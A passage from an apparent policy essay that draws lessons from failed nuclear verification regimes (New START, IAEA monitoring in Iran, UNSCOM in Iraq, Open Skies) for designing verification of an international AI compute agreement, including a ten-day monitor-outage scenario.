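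New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer didn't include verification. President Trump instead wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). No negotiations have begun. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised only a "dialogue" on nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Congress and the public also lost information, because the State Department's yearly compliance reports ended with the treaty, according to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*.

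### Iran's cameras

Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear program and accepted more monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that Iran kept complying at first, then gradually reduced its compliance.

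The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the compromise Iran accepted when it stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021. The cameras would keep recording, and the recordings would stay in Iran under seal until the deal was revived. This would have let the agency reconstruct what it had missed, but an incident at a workshop in Karaj that June damaged equipment and destroyed some of the data. In June 2022, as the agency's board censured Iran over undeclared uranium, Iran ordered the extra equipment removed, including 27 cameras. The agency thought it could still reconstruct the record if the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks, but Iran didn't allow that.

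Inspectors could still measure uranium at Iran's declared plants, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency says it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

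IAEA inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in Iran in 2025 but stopped again when war broke out in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that they inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter. The agency's director general told its board that it has been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). Iran's envoy blamed the attacks for the loss of access (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). This is partly fair, because the strikes interrupted inspections that were still tracking the uranium, but Iran had already been cutting access for four years.

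### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, had the right to inspect any site in Iraq for banned weapons. It relied on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. In early 1999 American newspapers reported, citing officials, that US agencies had used the inspection teams as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. By then Iraq had ended its cooperation, and the inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. UN inspectors didn't return until November 2002.

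Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it had concealed most of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so outsiders had good reason to think it was still hiding something.

Without inspectors, the United States had to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and defectors. Its 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts knew Iraq was good at concealment, so finding nothing didn't reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003 and found that Iraq didn't have the weapons.

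### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, let more than 30 countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory at short notice and share the photographs. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and suspected Russia of using its own flights to pick targets. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left in November. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass photographs to the United States, didn't get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021.

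The United States lost little, since its satellites take sharper pictures than the treaty allowed. European members with few satellites lost their flights over Russia two months before it invaded Ukraine. Commercial satellites had already shown Russian troops gathering, so the flights probably wouldn't have changed much. But every member could obtain the treaty's photographs and accepted them as genuine, which made them better evidence in a dispute than one government's secret images.

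### Five ways to lose access

| How access fails | Where it happened | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| A state suspends monitoring to gain something else | Russia in 2023; Iran in 2021 and 2022 | It postpones routine meetings, then sets unrelated conditions |
| The host suspects inspectors of spying | Iraq; to some extent Open Skies | It objects to inspectors' nationality, as when Iraq expelled the Americans in 1997 |
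| The evidence is too ambiguous to act on | Russia's warhead count | A state close to a limit stops giving data, and official findings change to "unable to determine" |
| A state knows of a breach but can't reveal how | Iran's Fordow plant | Accusations come without evidence |
| The agreement expires with no replacement | New START | The last permitted extension is running and nobody is negotiating |

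American intelligence agencies watched the underground plant at Fordow for several years before the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009. Coe and Vaynman cite research on why governments hesitate to expose cheating. Publicity can endanger the source and weaken other states' reasons to comply. But a government that makes accusations without giving evidence may not be believed. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized American accusations in 2020 because readers couldn't tell whether the government was protecting good evidence or had none.

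One of these failures can lead to another. Russia's suspension made its warhead count ambiguous, and the dispute over monitoring made a replacement treaty less likely. Warning signs usually appeared months before access was cut off, so an agreement could specify a response to each one. For example, it could require an emergency session within a week of a missed meeting, and require talks on a replacement to start two years before the agreement expires.

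### Questions for an AI agreement

Under New START, nothing happened automatically when one side stopped monitoring, and the United States took three months to put all its countermeasures in place. An AI agreement could require chips to stop training if they lose contact with their monitors. Monitors should also keep recording during a suspension, as monitoring cameras in Iran did for a while, and store an encrypted copy outside the country so that nobody can destroy the only record.

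The body that rules on a disputed finding can be blocked or can delay. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, called the treaty's commission "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. But the commission decided by consensus, so Russia could paralyze it by staying away. The IAEA's board can vote against a state's wishes, but it can also postpone action. After finding Iran in breach in June 2025, it put off the next mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran more chances, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). A better panel could meet without the accused state and would have a deadline, with a fixed outcome if the panel missed it.

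If access is suspended, each side can still learn some things alone. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with open material, such as news and scientific papers. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a public database of such material for AI. It would need no company's or government's consent, so it would remain available during a suspension, though it couldn't show what chips were computing. The parties could also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

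They should also keep the right to inspect without giving a reason. Under New START, each side chose which base to inspect. If each party to an AI agreement had ten such inspections a year, a state that heard of a hidden training run from a spy could send inspectors without exposing the spy. It would need to use some of the ten on sites it didn't suspect, so that its choices didn't reveal what it knew. The inspectorate could reduce the host's fear that inspectors are spies by buying its own equipment, letting the host examine it, and drawing its staff from several countries.

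**What response have the parties agreed beforehand?** The American countermeasures in 2023 were proportionate and reversible, but they left both sides knowing less. Shutting down chips or adding inspections would be a better response. Force can also destroy information. The strikes on Iran badly damaged its enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to find the uranium. The *AI 2040* plan would destroy a cheater's chips, which has a similar weakness because the cheater may already have copied the model elsewhere. Channels for warning about accidents should be in a separate agreement, like the one on missile launches, so that they survive a dispute over limits.

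### Ten days without reports

Suppose two rival states have banned undeclared training runs of 10^25 operations or more. A company in one of them owns the 100,000-chip data center described earlier. The data center's monitors stop reporting for ten days. The company says hackers disabled them and the chips were serving customers the whole time. In ten days the site could have performed about 3.5 x 10^25 operations, more than three times the limit.

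The company may well be telling the truth. If the agreement covers 200 sites and each has a 1% chance per year of a genuine failure this long, there is an 87% chance of at least one in any given year (1 - 0.99^200). The parties therefore can't treat every silence as cheating, but they also can't accept every report of a cyberattack, because a company could stage an attack.

| Time | With agreed steps | Without them |
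|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The company reports the failure within six hours. After 24 hours it must shut the chips down until a backup monitor works | The rival notices the silence and asks for an explanation |
| Day 3 | Inspectors arrive, copy the logs and read the electricity meter | The host state calls it a matter for its own police |
| Day 10 | The monitors are working again, and inspectors check them | Reports resume. The company has wiped the hacked machines, including their logs |
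| Day 20 | A panel rules, or the fixed outcome applies | The two governments are still arguing about whether there was an attack |
| Most computing that could be hidden | 3.5 x 10^24 operations, about a third of the limit | 3.5 x 10^25 operations |

The panel would only have to decide what the chips did, not whether the cyberattack was real. Parshall's figures imply that the site draws about 160 megawatts when busy. If the utility's meter shows that power use fell sharply after the first day, the chips were off. If it stayed near 160 megawatts, the company broke the shutdown rule, even if the attack was real. The panel could then compare customers' records with the computing used, and rerun some of the logged work.

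If the panel still couldn't tell whether the unexplained operations were training, a preset rule could count them all as training. They would then be deducted from the company's computing allowance, without anyone having to accuse it of cheating. That would be a small penalty for training a dangerous model, so evaluators should also test whether the company's next models are more capable than its declared training can explain.

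Without agreed steps, the rival would have satellite images and perhaps an intercepted message that it couldn't reveal. It might accuse the company anyway, fail to convince anyone, and stop its own reports in protest. The host state could then stop its reports too. Either an innocent failure or a real but unproven violation could end the agreement this way.

The host state could also refuse to follow agreed steps. But then the dispute would be about a missed deadline, which everyone can see, and the other parties would have a much clearer reason to respond.

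At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, an automatic shutdown lasting nine days would cost an honest company about $43 million. A rival could also attack the monitors to force a shutdown. A second reporting line on separate equipment would make that harder, and inspectors stationed nearby could vouch for the site in person. A common fund could compensate companies that turned out to be innocent.

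### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

The biggest difference is that AI capabilities can change much faster than nuclear forces. At the end of 2024, 22 months after Russia stopped sending data, the United States could still be confident that Russia wasn't far above the limits, because large nuclear forces change slowly. If AI training methods improve threefold each year, the same chips can do the work of about 7.5 times as many after 22 months. A rival's initial chip count would then be a much less reliable guide to what it could build.

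Small violations may also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The State Department judged that Russia's violations didn't threaten American national security, since a few warheads above the 1,550 limit hardly change the balance, but a single hidden training run might change it. Late inspections are also less useful with AI, because a data center's records may be gone by the time inspectors arrive. If inspectors get back into Iran next year, they can still look for the uranium.

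Private ownership is another difficulty. New START covered weapons that the two governments owned, but companies own most frontier data centers. A government may therefore have to pass a law before it can promise access, and the companies may challenge that law in court. Krawec thinks detailed hardware declarations have little chance for now, because no central body can compel companies to make them. Inspections are still possible under private ownership, since the IAEA already inspects privately run nuclear plants. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections at civilian sites to expose fewer military secrets, though that advantage would shrink if armed forces ran their models in the same buildings.

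Much of the comparison still holds because many of these failures had little to do with nuclear technology. Russia could boycott a commission that needed its consent, the United States could hide spies among inspectors it had lent to the UN, and nobody had to negotiate before New START expired. An AI agreement could fail in the same ways, and it would need much shorter deadlines to prevent that.
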